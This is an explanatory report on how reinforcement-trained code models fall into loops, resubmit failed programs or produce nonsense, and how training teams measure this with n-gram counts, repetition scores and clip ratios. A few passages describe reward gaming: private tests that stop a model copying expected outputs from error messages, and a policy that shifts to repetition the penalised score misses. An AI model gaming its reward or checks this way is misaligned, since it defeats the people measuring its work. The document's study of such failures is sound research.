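# Repetitive and degenerate output in reinforcement-trained code models: how it arises and how it is measured

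## Reinforcement training of code models and the kinds of repetition it can produce

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs. It generates one token (a word, a piece of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software draws one and appends it to the output. This continues until the model produces an end marker or the output reaches a length limit. Developers first train the model to imitate large amounts of existing text and code. Many then train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes programs, a computer runs them, and the training procedure makes the successful ones more likely. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists this as the newest of three stages that follow the initial training, after instruction tuning and tuning on human preferences.

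Reinforcement learning can make code models considerably better at programming, but it can also cause them to loop, resubmit the same failed program, or drift into nonsense. In bad cases the training run collapses, meaning that reward and accuracy fall sharply.

### One training step

Suppose a training step begins with a prompt to write a function that returns the median of a list. The model being trained is called the *policy*, meaning the model viewed as a probability distribution over the next token. Because each token is drawn at random from this distribution, the policy can give different answers to the same prompt. In this example it writes four, and each complete answer is called a *rollout*.

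In a rollout, recent models often write a long stretch of reasoning before the program, and a loop can start in the reasoning, in a code comment or in the program itself. The token limits used in training can leave plenty of room for a loop. In *COBALT*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) allowed 6,144 tokens per response when they trained models to write and repair competition programs. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) began with a limit of 16,384 tokens for a model that writes kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors.

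Next, a *verifier* scores each rollout, for example by running unit tests on code or checking the answer to a multiple-choice question (*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, 2026). Papers differ widely in how they turn test results into a reward. In *RLEF*, Gehring, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave 1 if the final program passed every test, −1 if it failed any, and −0.2 for a response that contained no valid code. Chen and colleagues scored the correctness part of their reward in steps: 1.0 for passing every test, 0.2 for passing at least half, 0 for passing some but fewer than half, and −0.1 for passing none. Baronio and colleagues wanted kernels to be fast as well as correct, so a correct kernel received 0.3 plus its speed relative to a reference implementation.

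Say that one of the four median functions passes and earns 1, while the other three earn 0. A reward by itself does not show whether an answer was good for this policy on this prompt, so the training procedure compares it with a baseline. The difference is the *advantage*. In *GRPO*, the method most of the recent code work uses, the baseline comes from the other answers to the same prompt. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) gives the usual formula:

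Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With rewards 1, 0, 0, 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the passing program gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failing one gets about −0.58.

The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the passing program and lowers the probability of those in the failing ones. In the basic version, every token in a rollout carries the same advantage, so a pointless comment in the passing program gets 1.73, the same as the line that computes the median. If all four programs earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group gives no learning signal. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* skips such groups, as does *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned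 Tests* (2026), which is also about code.

GRPO is a variant of PPO and keeps its main safeguard, a limit on how far one update can move the policy. The procedure divides each token's new probability by its old one and stops rewarding changes that take this ratio outside a fixed band. For example, with a band of 20 percent, if a token in a successful rollout starts at probability 0.10, the procedure stops rewarding increases once it reaches 0.12. Practitioners often loosen the upper limit. Baronio and colleagues set it at 28 percent, and Chen and colleagues at 40 percent. Engineers call this "clipping", but it is unrelated to the *clip ratio*, which is the share of outputs that hit the length limit.

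PPO usually gets its baseline from a second network, the value model, which predicts how much reward is still to come. If the value model predicts 0.2 and the actual reward is 1, the advantage is 0.8. GRPO does not use this network, so it takes less memory and compute.

A *KL penalty* also matters for repetition. It discourages the policy from straying too far from the model it started as, and is named for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Gehring and colleagues subtracted β · log(π/ρ) from the reward, where π is the probability that the current policy gives a response, ρ is the probability under the original model, and β is a constant that sets the penalty's strength. This lowers the reward by 2.3β for a response that has become ten times as likely. Other implementations put the penalty in the training objective instead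 of the reward. In practice, β can be very small. Chen and colleagues set it to 0.0001, and Baronio and colleagues set it to 0 so that their model could move freely away from the original.

### Returns when there are several turns

Many training set-ups let the model try a problem more than once. Gehring and colleagues trained Llama models with PPO on competition problems, allowing up to three attempts at each. Public tests check each program the model submits, and the model receives any failures as text. A separate set of private tests, whose results the model never sees, helps to decide the reward, so that the model isn't rewarded for copying expected outputs from the error messages.

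Credit now has to reach backwards in time, since a failed first attempt may have made a good third one possible. The *return* at turn t is the sum of the rewards from that turn onward, with later rewards shrunk by a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + … up to the last turn

The scoring rule of Baronio and colleagues gives a correct kernel 0.3 plus its speed as a multiple of the reference speed. In an invented run of three kernels, the first is wrong and scores 0. The second is correct at half the reference speed and scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The third is correct at 1.2 times the reference speed and scores 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.5.

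| Turn | Score | Return, γ = 0.4 | Return, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.16 × 1.5 = 0.56 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Baronio and colleagues chose γ = 0.4 for their final run. At that value, the wrong first kernel gets some credit for what followed, but less than the kernels that worked. At γ = 1, it gets as much credit as the second kernel and more than the best one. Gehring and colleagues used γ = 1, but they gave a pass-or-fail reward at the end of the attempt, so there were not several scores to add up.

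The effect of the discount factor γ depends on whether it is applied per turn or per token. A γ of 0.4 is a moderate discount per turn, but per token it would shrink a reward ten tokens away to about one ten-thousandth of its size.

### Four things that go by the name of repetition

People who complain that a code model "repeats itself" can mean at least four kinds of repetition. These kinds appear in different places, and a check that catches one can easily miss the others.

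**Verbatim loops.** The same token sequence comes again and again within one output, often until the length limit:

```python
def count_vowels(text):
    total = 0
    total = 0
    total = 0
    total = 0
```

A code model may repeat a single digit, a line, or a whole function definition. *Code Copycat Conundrum* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports examples of each in the output of 19 code models.

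**Structural repetition.** Here the names and values change and the grammatical pattern stays the same:

```python
def days_in_month(m):
    if m == 1: return 31
    elif m == 2: return 28
    elif m == 3: return 31
    # ... branches 4 to 11 ...
    elif m == 12: return 31
    elif m == 13: return 30
    elif m == 14: return 31
```

No two of these branches are identical, so a search for exact copies finds nothing. *Rethinking Repetition Problems of LLMs in Code Generation* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this form of repetition and reports that it is more common in code than exact copying. The definition replaces the program with its sequence of grammar symbols, going no deeper than statements. Every `elif` branch above then reduces to the same four symbols: `elif`, a condition, a colon, and a block of code. If the reduced sequence is r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the program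 contains structural repetition when a stretch of k symbols is immediately repeated, so that rᵢ₊ₖ = rᵢ for every position i in the stretch. A verbatim loop also meets this condition, but Dong and colleagues exclude exact copies from the term to keep the two distinct, and this report does the same.

**Repeated submissions.** The model gets a second turn and hands in the program it has already tried, unchanged or nearly so:

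```python
# turn 1: crashes on an empty list
def largest(xs):
    return max(xs)

# turn 2: written after the error message
def largest(values):
    return max(values)
```

Neither program repeats anything internally, so the fault shows only when one compares the two turns. Gehring and colleagues compared successive programs by measuring how many short character sequences they share. Before reinforcement training, their models often returned the same code despite feedback that pointed out the error, but afterwards they made larger edits. So reinforcement learning does not always increase repetition.

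**Duplicate samples.** Independent answers to one prompt turn out to be the same program:

```python
# sample 1
def is_even(n): return n % 2 == 0

# sample 2
def is_even(n): return n % 2 == 0

# sample 3
def is_even(x): return x % 2 == 0
```

Each duplicate sample is fine on its own. Unlike a repeated submission, it doesn't show that the policy failed to respond to feedback, because the policy generated each sample without access to the others.

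### Nonsense that does not repeat

Reports of failed training runs tend to mention loops and gibberish together. Baronio and colleagues, for instance, describe "repetitive and nonsensical outputs" that appeared when they trained their kernel-writing model for too long. They call all of it junk and do not say how much was repetition. Their early warning sign was a change in how the model began its reasoning. The base model always started with the word "Okay" and a comma, but after about 40 training steps it began to open with oddities such as "Okay Amigos", which a loop detector would not flag.

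Liu and colleagues use a different classification, which includes "random repetition", a long run of random content such as digits that continues to the length limit. An invented example is `seed = 8203917465501938…`, continuing with no pattern. Nothing in it recurs, and it fits none of the four kinds above, but like a verbatim loop it does not stop on its own. Chen and colleagues ran into a similar pair of problems in preliminary tests of their two base models. Some outputs repeated endlessly, while others kept reasoning inside code comments and never finished the program. Chen and colleagues give no counts for either problem.

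### When repetition is a fault

Good code contains repetition: a test file has one assertion after another, a lookup table has rows of the same shape, and a function that handles six file types probably has six similar branches. Even two neighbouring `elif` branches satisfy the formal definition of structural repetition, so code can meet the definition without having anything wrong with it. Most of the 20 repetition patterns that Liu and colleagues catalogued involve everyday constructions: test statements, dictionary entries, array elements, assignments, and conditional branches.

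The same study measured human-written solutions to two sets of short Python exercises. Only 0.5 percent of lines exactly repeated another line in the same solution, but 11.1 percent were repeats by a looser measure that groups lines differing by a few tokens. Near-repetition is therefore normal even in short human-written programs, and longer ones with tables and test suites may well contain more. Python's grammar allows any number of `elif` branches, but Dong and colleagues observe that longer runs of repeats are rarer in human code.

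Repetition becomes degenerate in either of two cases: it adds nothing to the task, or it prevents the output from ending.

Whether a repeat adds anything depends on the task. In the month function above, the first twelve branches are necessary and the thirteenth is not, although all have the same form. Sometimes one can measure what a repeat adds. *Ockhamareto* (2026) trains a model to write concise test suites and runs each suite against a pool of mutants, which are copies of a program with small planted bugs. Each test earns credit for the mutants it is the first to catch. A tenth assertion that catches only what the first nine have caught earns no credit, even if its numbers look different. Ordinary programs have no such ready measure, and passing the tests is not a substitute, since a correct program can contain any amount of unnecessary code.

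Failure to end is easier to see and usually does more damage. A list of prime numbers may be right in every entry and still ruin the program if the closing bracket never comes. Dong and colleagues note that the unfinished code does not compile and that the repeats take the place of functions the program needed. In a preliminary analysis, Liu and colleagues collected 10,399 snippets with repetition, and 9,346 of them, about 90 percent, had run past the token limit. Their main experiments used a low limit of 512 tokens, so some of those outputs might have ended by themselves with more room. Neither study examined reinforcement training, but there too a program that breaks off in the middle will normally fail its tests.

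Resubmitting a failed program unchanged is useless if the program is wrong, because the result is already known, but it is the right response if the test is wrong. Chen and colleagues tested the second case by swapping the expected outputs of two public tests in each problem. One of their trained models solved 47.0 percent of the altered problems at the first attempt but 41.4 percent at turn 8, because it had edited correct programs to satisfy false feedback. These solve rates don't show how often the model resubmitted a program unchanged. A reward that penalized every unchanged resubmission would presumably lead to more of these harmful edits.

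A user who asks for a function needs only one correct answer and loses nothing if three more samples would have been identical. In GRPO training, however, four identical samples earn equal rewards, so every advantage is zero and the computation that produced them is wasted. Four copies of a wrong program are worse, because the group then contains no better answer for the update to favour.

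## How repetition is measured during training

Reinforcement training produces far more text than anyone can read. In one set of mathematics runs, *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) sampled 8 answers to each of 64 problems at every step, which gave 512 responses of up to 8,192 tokens each. A run lasted 500 or 1,000 steps. Teams therefore compute a few numbers at each step and track how they change. Each number is sensitive to only some kinds of repetition, so a flat curve can mean that nothing is wrong or that the output repeats in a way the number doesn't capture.

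### Counting repeated stretches

The simplest check for verbatim loops counts *n-grams*, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, used it on finished reasoning models solving competition mathematics. They counted a response as looping if some 30-gram occurred in it at least 20 times. A program can tally the 8,163 overlapping 30-grams in an 8,192-token response in one pass, in a tiny fraction of the time it took to generate the response.

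The n is large because short phrases also recur in healthy reasoning. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which also trained mainly on mathematics, searches for "wait," and "recheck" as signs that a model is checking its own work. A rule that counted 20 occurrences of a single word would flag many of those responses.

A rule with a large n and a high count detects a loop only after it has run for a while. If the repeated unit is p tokens long, the twentieth occurrence of a 30-gram starts 19p tokens after the first, so the loop needs at least 30 + 19p tokens. That is 106 tokens for a four-token line such as `total = 0` with its line break, and 7,630 tokens for a 400-token function. A policy trained with the 6,144-token limit that Chen and colleagues used could repeat such a function until the cut-off without ever meeting the rule.

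Paraphrased repetition is harder to measure. Pipis and colleagues describe a small model that kept re-deriving the same fact about a word puzzle before it fell into exact repetition. On another problem, it made a mistake, reached a contradiction and started over, then repeated the same mistake and contradiction several times in a row. A reader would call both loops, but the 30-gram rule counts only repeated wording and requires 20 repeats, far more than in the second example.

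The rule can also raise false alarms on code. If each zero and each comma is one token, a written-out list of forty zeros has 79 tokens, and its most frequent 30-gram occurs 25 times. Such lists are uncommon, but they do appear in tables of constants and empty game boards.

*NPG-Muse* (2025), which trains models on hard graph problems, describes a more flexible detector. It still matches only exact text, but the repeated text can be any length above a minimum, rather than a fixed n, as long as it occurs a minimum number of times. The detector builds a *suffix automaton*, a compact graph that represents every substring of the output, and computes how often each substring occurs. It then reports one of them, preferring frequent and long ones, with its count and starting position. Because the running time grows in proportion to the length of the output, *NPG-Muse* recommends the method for designing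 rewards as well as for monitoring.

### The repetition score

A yes-or-no rule treats a response with 19 copies of a line the same as one with none. Cheng and colleagues instead logged a graded measure, which they call the *repetition score*. They compute it by comparing the *suffixes* of a response, where a suffix is everything from some position to the end. *Cascade* (2026), a paper on indexing large text collections, defines the *longest common prefix* of two suffixes as the length of the longest stretch that begins both. In the word "banana", the suffixes "anana" and "ana" both begin with "ana", so their longest common prefix is 3. Two suffixes of ordinary prose rarely share more than their first few words, but in a loop many pairs share hundreds.

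Cheng and colleagues compute these lengths for all pairs of suffixes, with a function they took from the Open-Reasoner-Zero project. They call a response highly repetitive if its score is above 0.2. The *high repetition ratio* is the share of such responses among those collected for training. Their paper does not print the formula that turns the lengths into a score, and the threshold means little without it. One natural choice is to sort the suffixes alphabetically, add up the longest common prefixes of neighbours in the sorted list, and divide by the number of substrings in a text of n tokens:

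score = (sum of neighbouring longest common prefixes) / (n(n + 1) / 2)

The score is the share of all substrings that repeat an earlier one. For "banana", counted in letters, the sorted suffixes are a, ana, anana, banana, na and nana. Neighbouring suffixes share prefixes of lengths 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2, which add up to 6. The word has 21 substrings, of which 15 are distinct, so the score is 6/21, or about 0.29. Very short texts can score high without being degenerate. All the scores calculated below use this formula, and another normalisation would give different numbers for the same text.

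Comparing every pair of suffixes directly would be slow, because a response of 8,192 tokens has about 33.6 million pairs. Sorting the suffixes avoids most of that work. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) used a sorted list of suffixes, called a *suffix array*, to find copied passages in training data. According to the paper, software can build a suffix array in time proportional to the length of the text, and the array takes 8 bytes per token. A response at the 8,192-token limit therefore needs 64 kilobytes.

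If a loop with a short unit fills a fraction f of the response, the score is roughly f², so the loop must fill about 45 percent of the response to pass 0.2. A response with 7,000 tokens of sound reasoning followed by a 1,192-token loop scores about 0.02, although it never reaches an answer. The 30-gram rule would flag it if the repeated unit was no longer than 61 tokens. The score can also exceed 0.2 for normal behaviour, such as copying a finished draft into the answer. A response that consists of a draft program and an exact copy of it as the final answer scores about 0.25. The 30-gram rule would not flag this response, because two copies are far below its threshold of 20.

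Cheng and colleagues say that the score does not detect repetition reworded with near-synonyms, which n-gram counts also miss. In their run, withholding the reward from responses that looped did little to prevent collapse, because the policy moved to kinds of repetition that the score does not register. A falling repetition score is therefore weaker evidence that repetition is decreasing when the same score helps to set the reward.

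Researchers sometimes also need to know where a loop starts. Hu and colleagues marked every token after the start of the first notable repetitive pattern so they could examine the training signal on those tokens alone. In one of their examples, the policy correctly calculates an expected number of card pairs as 1352/51, then tries to simplify the fraction and writes "52 × 26 / 51" over and over. A single flag for the whole response would not separate the correct derivation from the loop.

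### A worked example

The two measures can be tried on a loop and on a legitimate piece of repetitive code. The loop is the `count_vowels` function from the previous section, now with 30 copies of the same line:

```python
def count_vowels(text):
    total = 0
    total = 0
    total = 0
    # ... 30 copies in all
```

The legitimate code is a list of 30 tests for the same function, each with a different word:

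```python
assert count_vowels("cat") == 1
assert count_vowels("tree") == 2
assert count_vowels("banana") == 3
# ... 30 tests in all
```

Now give every variable in the loop its own name:

```python
def count_vowels(text):
    total1 = 0
    total2 = 0
    total3 = 0
    # ... up to total30
```

To keep the arithmetic simple, each name, number, string, symbol and line break counts as one token. Indentation and the comments that stand for missing lines do not count. A real tokenizer would split some of these tokens and change the figures slightly.

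| Text | Tokens | Occurrences of the most frequent 30-gram | Repetition score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, 10 copies | 47 | 3 | 0.62 |
| Loop, 30 copies | 127 | 23 | 0.85 |
| 30 tests | 240 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Loop with renamed variables, 30 lines | 127 | 1 | 0.02 |

Both measures distinguish the 30-copy loop from the tests. In the tests, a new word appears every eight tokens, so any stretch of 30 tokens contains at least three new words and cannot occur twice. With 10 copies of the line, the 30-gram rule no longer applies, but the score is still far above 0.2.

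The renamed loop passes both checks, scoring slightly below the tests. It is no more useful than the original, since the function still only sets variables to zero. The same grammatical pattern, an assignment of a number to a name, still repeats 30 times in a row. Detecting this structural repetition requires comparing grammar symbols, which a later section describes. Such a comparison would also match the 30 tests, because they share one pattern too.

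Lowering the thresholds does not solve the problem. A detector that flags any stretch of at least 32 characters occurring at least 8 times does better on the loop, catching it after 10 copies, but it can also flag a good test file. This happens when the tests are inside a test function, indented by four spaces, and at least eight of them expect the answer 2 and are followed by another test. The text from the closing quotation mark of one word to the opening quotation mark of the next is then the same 33 characters each time. With a shorter function name, the same file would not be flagged. Thresholds that work for prose or mathematics therefore need to be checked against real code before use.

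### The clip ratio

The clip ratio, the share of responses cut off at the length limit, can be computed without analyzing the text because the generation software records which responses it cut off. Cheng and colleagues logged it alongside the repetition score because a collapsed model often repeats itself until it reaches the limit.

The clip ratio catches some failures that text matching cannot, such as an endless run of random digits or a loop of paraphrases. But it misses every loop that ends before the length limit, and it counts legitimate solutions that were cut off at the limit, which are more common on hard problems.

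When the clip ratio rises, it is worth checking the repetition score for the same step. If most of the clipped responses score high, the policy is probably looping. If they score low, the cause may be longer reasoning, paraphrased repetition or nonsense, and someone has to read a few of them to find out which.

### Opening words as an early warning

Loops are a late symptom in some runs. Baronio and colleagues used odd openings in their kernel-writing model's responses as an earlier signal. They logged the share of responses that did not begin with the usual "Okay" followed by a comma, and called it the "Not Okay Ratio". The ratio started to rise around step 48, about 15 steps before junk output appeared. They also plotted the clip ratio as a sign of responses that junk had cut short.

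Fifteen steps is enough time to stop a run and go back to an earlier checkpoint. The check makes one comparison of a few characters per response, so it needs the least computation of the text measures here.

The opening-phrase ratio is also the least direct measure, because it detects only a departure from the policy's usual opening, which is not itself repetition. The evidence linking it to later junk output comes from one base model and one kind of task. The ratio can't be used on a model without a fixed opening phrase, and changing the prompt format partway through training could be enough to make it jump. It would also miss a policy that still opens with "Okay" but starts looping 5,000 tokens later.

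Logging each turn separately helps when an attempt has several turns. Baronio and colleagues saw junk appear first in the final turn of an attempt. In a four-turn set-up, if 8 percent of final-turn outputs are junk and the other turns are clean, the overall share is only 2 percent.

### Comparing whole programs

None of these measures detects a repeated submission or a duplicate sample. Detecting those requires comparing programs. It makes sense to extract the code first, because the reasoning around two identical programs will usually differ.

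Exact matching, perhaps after removing comments and blank space, is fast and gives no false positives, but it misses a repeat if a single name has changed. Character similarity can still catch such repeats. Gehring and colleagues used chrF, a score from translation research that combines the share of the new program's short character sequences found in the old program with the share of the old program's found in the new one. They applied it to models before and after training, with 20 attempts at each problem and 5,640 attempts in total, so their figures don't show how repetition changed from step to step during training.

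A similarity score is hard to turn into a count of repeated submissions. The two-line function `largest` from the earlier example returns `max(xs)` and crashes on an empty list. Edit similarity is 1 minus the number of single-character edits divided by the length of the longer program. Renaming `xs` to `values` takes 10 edits in a program of 43 characters, for a similarity of 0.77, and the function still crashes. Changing `max(xs)` to `max(xs, default=None)` fixes the crash and takes 14 edits in 49 characters, for a similarity of 0.71. To count the renamed program as a repeat and the repaired one as new, a cut-off would have to fall in the narrow gap between these scores. In a longer program, the same two changes would both score close to 1.

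Matching *syntax trees* handles this case better. A parser turns each program into a tree of its grammatical parts, and the comparison replaces the names the program defines with placeholders, assigned in order of appearance. The renamed function then has the same tree as the original, while the repaired one has a different tree. Built-in names such as `max` have to stay, because swapping `max` for `min` changes what the program does.

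Comparing syntax trees fails when code has a syntax error and can't be parsed. This is common among failed submissions, so the method needs to fall back on comparing plain text. It also treats programs as different when they do the same thing in different ways. For example, `sorted(xs)[-1]` and `max(xs)` have different trees, but both return the same value for a list of numbers and crash on an empty list. If a policy submits `max(xs)` in the first turn and `sorted(xs)[-1]` in the second, it has repeated its mistake, but the method doesn't detect this. Running both programs on the same inputs would reveal the repetition, but only for the inputs tested.

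The same tools work for duplicate samples. A convenient measure is the duplicate share, which is 1 minus the ratio of distinct programs to samples. Of the three `is_even` functions in the previous section, two are identical and the third differs in one variable name. Exact matching therefore finds two distinct programs and a duplicate share of one third, while tree matching finds one distinct program and a share of two thirds. Comparing duplicate shares from two papers therefore requires knowing which kind of matching each used.

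The computation needed to measure repetition is rarely an obstacle. For exact or tree matching, the software reduces each program to a short fingerprint and counts the distinct fingerprints. Character similarity requires comparing every pair of programs, which means 120 comparisons per problem for 16 samples.

### Separate curves for rewarded and unrewarded outputs

A single repetition share for all outputs can hide a rise in repetition among successful answers. That rise matters most because the training update reinforces loops in successful answers, while discouraging them in failed ones.

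In a hypothetical training run, each batch has 512 outputs, of which 112 pass the tests and 400 fail. At one step, 60 failing outputs and no passing ones contain loops. Fifty steps later, 55 failing outputs and 5 passing ones do. The overall share of outputs with loops is 11.7 percent both times, but the share among passing outputs has risen from 0 to 4.5 percent, and the update has started to reinforce loops.

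Cheng and colleagues plotted response length, clip ratio and repetition separately for correct and incorrect answers during mathematics training. Incorrect answers were longer and more repetitive for hundreds of steps without visible harm. Among correct answers, the clip ratio and the high repetition ratio both stayed at zero until step 361, four steps before the run collapsed. In a combined curve, the first few repetitive correct answers would have been hard to notice among the incorrect ones.

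When the reward gives partial credit, a program that passes half of its tests can have a positive advantage if the other programs in its group did worse. Splitting outputs by the sign of the advantage therefore reflects the training update more closely than splitting them by whether they passed all their tests.

Splitting responses by correctness also makes each group smaller and the curves noisier. If 250 of the 512 responses in a step are correct and none of them loops, the true looping rate among correct responses could still be as high as about 1.2 percent, using the rule of three for a 95 percent upper bound. Finding no loops over many consecutive steps is much stronger evidence of a low rate than finding none in a single step.

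### Temperature, length limit and choice of prompts

A policy's repetition share can vary greatly with how one samples from it. The *sampling temperature* probably has the biggest influence. At temperature 1, the software draws tokens with the model's own probabilities. At lower values it favours likely tokens more strongly, and at 0 it always takes the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding.

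Pipis and colleagues sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, using problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. All the reasoning models they tested looped at low temperatures. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained to imitate the larger QwQ-32B, looped in about 30 percent of its responses at temperature 0, compared with 4 percent for QwQ-32B. Looping largely disappeared at higher temperatures, but the small model still wrote much longer responses than QwQ-32B, so response length is a poor measure of repetition.

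Training usually uses temperatures at the high end of this range. Cheng and colleagues and Hu and colleagues sampled at 1.0, and Baronio and colleagues at 0.9. A training curve may therefore show almost no repetition even though the same policy would loop often for a user who runs it at 0.2. Measuring at the training temperature is still the right way to see what the policy is learning from, but measuring how the model will behave in use requires separate samples at the temperature users will choose.

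The length limit matters because a loop needs room before it meets a threshold. Under the 30-gram rule, the longest repeated unit that can possibly trigger a flag, even in a response that loops from its first token, is as follows:

| Length limit (tokens) | Longest unit the rule can flag (tokens) |
|---|---|
| 512 | 25 |
| 6,144 | 321 |
| 8,192 | 429 |
| 16,384 | 860 |

The repetition score also depends on the token limit. Suppose a response falls into a short loop after 4,000 tokens and stays there until the software cuts it off. It scores about 0.12 with a limit of 6,144 tokens, 0.26 with 8,192, and 0.57 with 16,384. Only the two longer versions count as highly repetitive, although the behaviour is the same in all three. Scoring only the last 1,000 tokens would give nearly 1 in each case.

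Changing the token limit during a run causes an abrupt change in the curves. Baronio and colleagues raised theirs from about 16,000 to 22,000 tokens at step 30 because responses were getting longer. Right after such an increase, the clip ratio will tend to drop because long, non-repetitive answers now fit, and the repetition scores of the remaining loops will tend to rise. Both can happen without any change in the policy.

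Harder prompts can also increase looping. Pipis and colleagues found that OpenThinker3-1.5B, at temperature 0, looped in 51 percent of its responses to the 20 problems that were hardest for it and 13 percent of its responses to the 20 easiest. Some training runs deliberately move to harder problems. Hu and colleagues finished training their largest model on about 13,000 problems that it had solved fewer than 4 times in 64 attempts. A jump in looping at such a switch could come entirely from the new problems. Sampling a small fixed set of prompts every few steps, with the same temperature and length limit, gives a curve free of these effects.

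## Why language models repeat themselves before reinforcement training

Reinforcement training starts from a model that has learned to imitate text. That model usually loops to some extent, so some of the repetition in a training run is present at step 0. Most of the detailed evidence on the causes of this repetition comes from prose, mathematics and artificial puzzles. Studies of code measure how often models repeat themselves but do little to test why.

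### Each repetition makes the next more likely

The best-documented cause is *self-reinforcement*, in which a model becomes more likely to repeat a passage each time the passage appears. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Learning to Break the Loop*, using a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They gave the model a sentence repeated 100 times and recorded the probability of every token in each copy. More than 90 percent of the tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. The average token probability kept rising with further copies, then levelled off. Strings of random words also showed the effect, but the probabilities for ordinary sentences started higher and rose faster.

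Xu and colleagues suggest that the model repeats itself because it learned a shortcut. Names and set phrases recur in most documents, so when the last few words match an earlier passage, copying the next word is often right. In a loop, the last few words always match an earlier passage, so the shortcut would keep the model repeating. The model did not learn this from sentences repeated back to back, since only about 0.02 percent of sentences in its training text are repeated that way.

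Small increases in each token's probability make a whole line much more likely to repeat. Suppose a model sampled at temperature 1 is repeating a 20-token line. If each token has probability 0.9, the whole line repeats with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. At 0.99 per token, the probability is about 0.82, and at 0.999 it is about 0.98. A loop that most samples would leave after one copy can therefore become very hard to leave after ten.

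Later work confirms the effect and finds a limit to it. *Repetitions are not all alike* (2025) tracked the first ten cycles of loops in greedy output and found that probabilities rose both in loops that arose naturally and in loops triggered by a repetitive prompt. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) repeated a word many times and measured its probability at two later positions. Directly after the repeated block, the probability rose with the number of copies and levelled off by about 20. One clause later, it rose at first but had fallen from its peak by 30 copies in all 13 models tested. Self-reinforcement therefore seems to favour continuing an unbroken run more than using the repeated words in general.

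Structural repetition can also reinforce itself. In a single example from Dong and colleagues, the code model CodeLlama wrote one `elif` branch after another at temperature 0. The conditions and values differed each time, but the probability of the word `elif` and the average probability of all tokens in the branch both tended to rise. In human code, by contrast, a long chain of branches becomes less likely to continue as it grows.

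Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, examined the internal activity of reasoning models as they fell into loops on arithmetic and logic puzzles. The models often repeated the same ideas in different words before they began repeating text exactly. When exact repetition began, a model's uncertainty about the next token dropped almost to zero, and its internal states for the same token in successive cycles became nearly identical. The model attended mainly to the very first tokens and the most recent ones, and in a loop the most recent ones are all copies of earlier text.

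### Repetition in the training text

Self-reinforcement explains why a loop continues better than it explains why one starts. Repetition in the training data may be one reason loops start. In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) sorted the documents in each of five text collections by how repetitive they were, divided each collection into six parts of equal length, and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Within every collection, models trained on more repetitive parts wrote more repetitive text. The models also greatly amplified the repetition. In one Wikipedia collection, 3.6 percent of word pairs in human text repeated an earlier pair in the same passage, compared with 47 percent in the greedy output of a model trained on that collection.

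They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned Llama 2, a larger model, on different instruction data:

| Fine-tuning data | Repeated word pairs in the data | Repeated word pairs in the output |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% |
| Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Alpaca plus Wikipedia-based instructions | 9.7% | 41.6% |
| Wikipedia-based instructions only | 10.3% | 54.1% |

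These datasets differ in much more than repetition, so the table can't isolate the cause. A second experiment comes closer to doing so. Li and colleagues hid some of the repeated phrases from the model's attention during training, so that it could not rely on them to predict the next word. The share of repeated word pairs in the output fell from 47 to 10 percent, while hiding words at random reduced it only to 38 percent. This model also became worse at predicting real text, as one would expect if copying is partly a useful skill.

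Other researchers look for the cause in the network itself, particularly in *induction heads*, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of four Gemma 4 models that looped when asked for long factual lists. In one model, changing a single neuron stopped every loop on the prompts used to find it, while another model needed changes to 1,062 neurons. On new prompts and random seeds, the edits cut looping outputs across the four models from 46 to 12 out of 384. But the neurons that seemed most responsible differed between looping outputs, so the edits do not reveal a general loop mechanism.

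The two explanations are compatible, because training data shape the weights. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) cites evidence that the frequency of repeated word pairs in the data determines whether induction heads form. It also notes that the causal experiments each train a few models with one recipe, and that nobody has compared a broad set of independently trained models on the same measure.

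### What code corpora add

Code gives a model more repetition to learn from. Liu and colleagues report that 3.3 percent of three-word sequences in human solutions to short Python exercises are repeats, compared with 0.9 percent in ordinary human text. They trace the difference to habits of programmers and show examples from training corpora: functions that someone copied and changed slightly, runs of similar assignments, tests that differ in one value, and old versions left in comments. An invented case of the last looks like this:

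```python
# def area(w, h):
#     return w * h
def area(w, h):
    return float(w * h)
```

A model trained on this file can predict it well by copying the commented lines nearly word for word. Liu and colleagues did not retrain a model on a corpus without such passages, so their explanation of the cause remains a hypothesis, though the experiments on prose make it plausible.

The output of their 19 code models fits the hypothesis. In Python solutions, the share of lines that exactly repeated another line ranged from 1.3 percent for WizardCoder to 35.7 percent for the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, compared with 0.5 percent for humans. Greedy decoding probably raised these figures. Whole functions were among the most common repeats, perhaps because a model that keeps generating after it finishes the requested function has little else to write.

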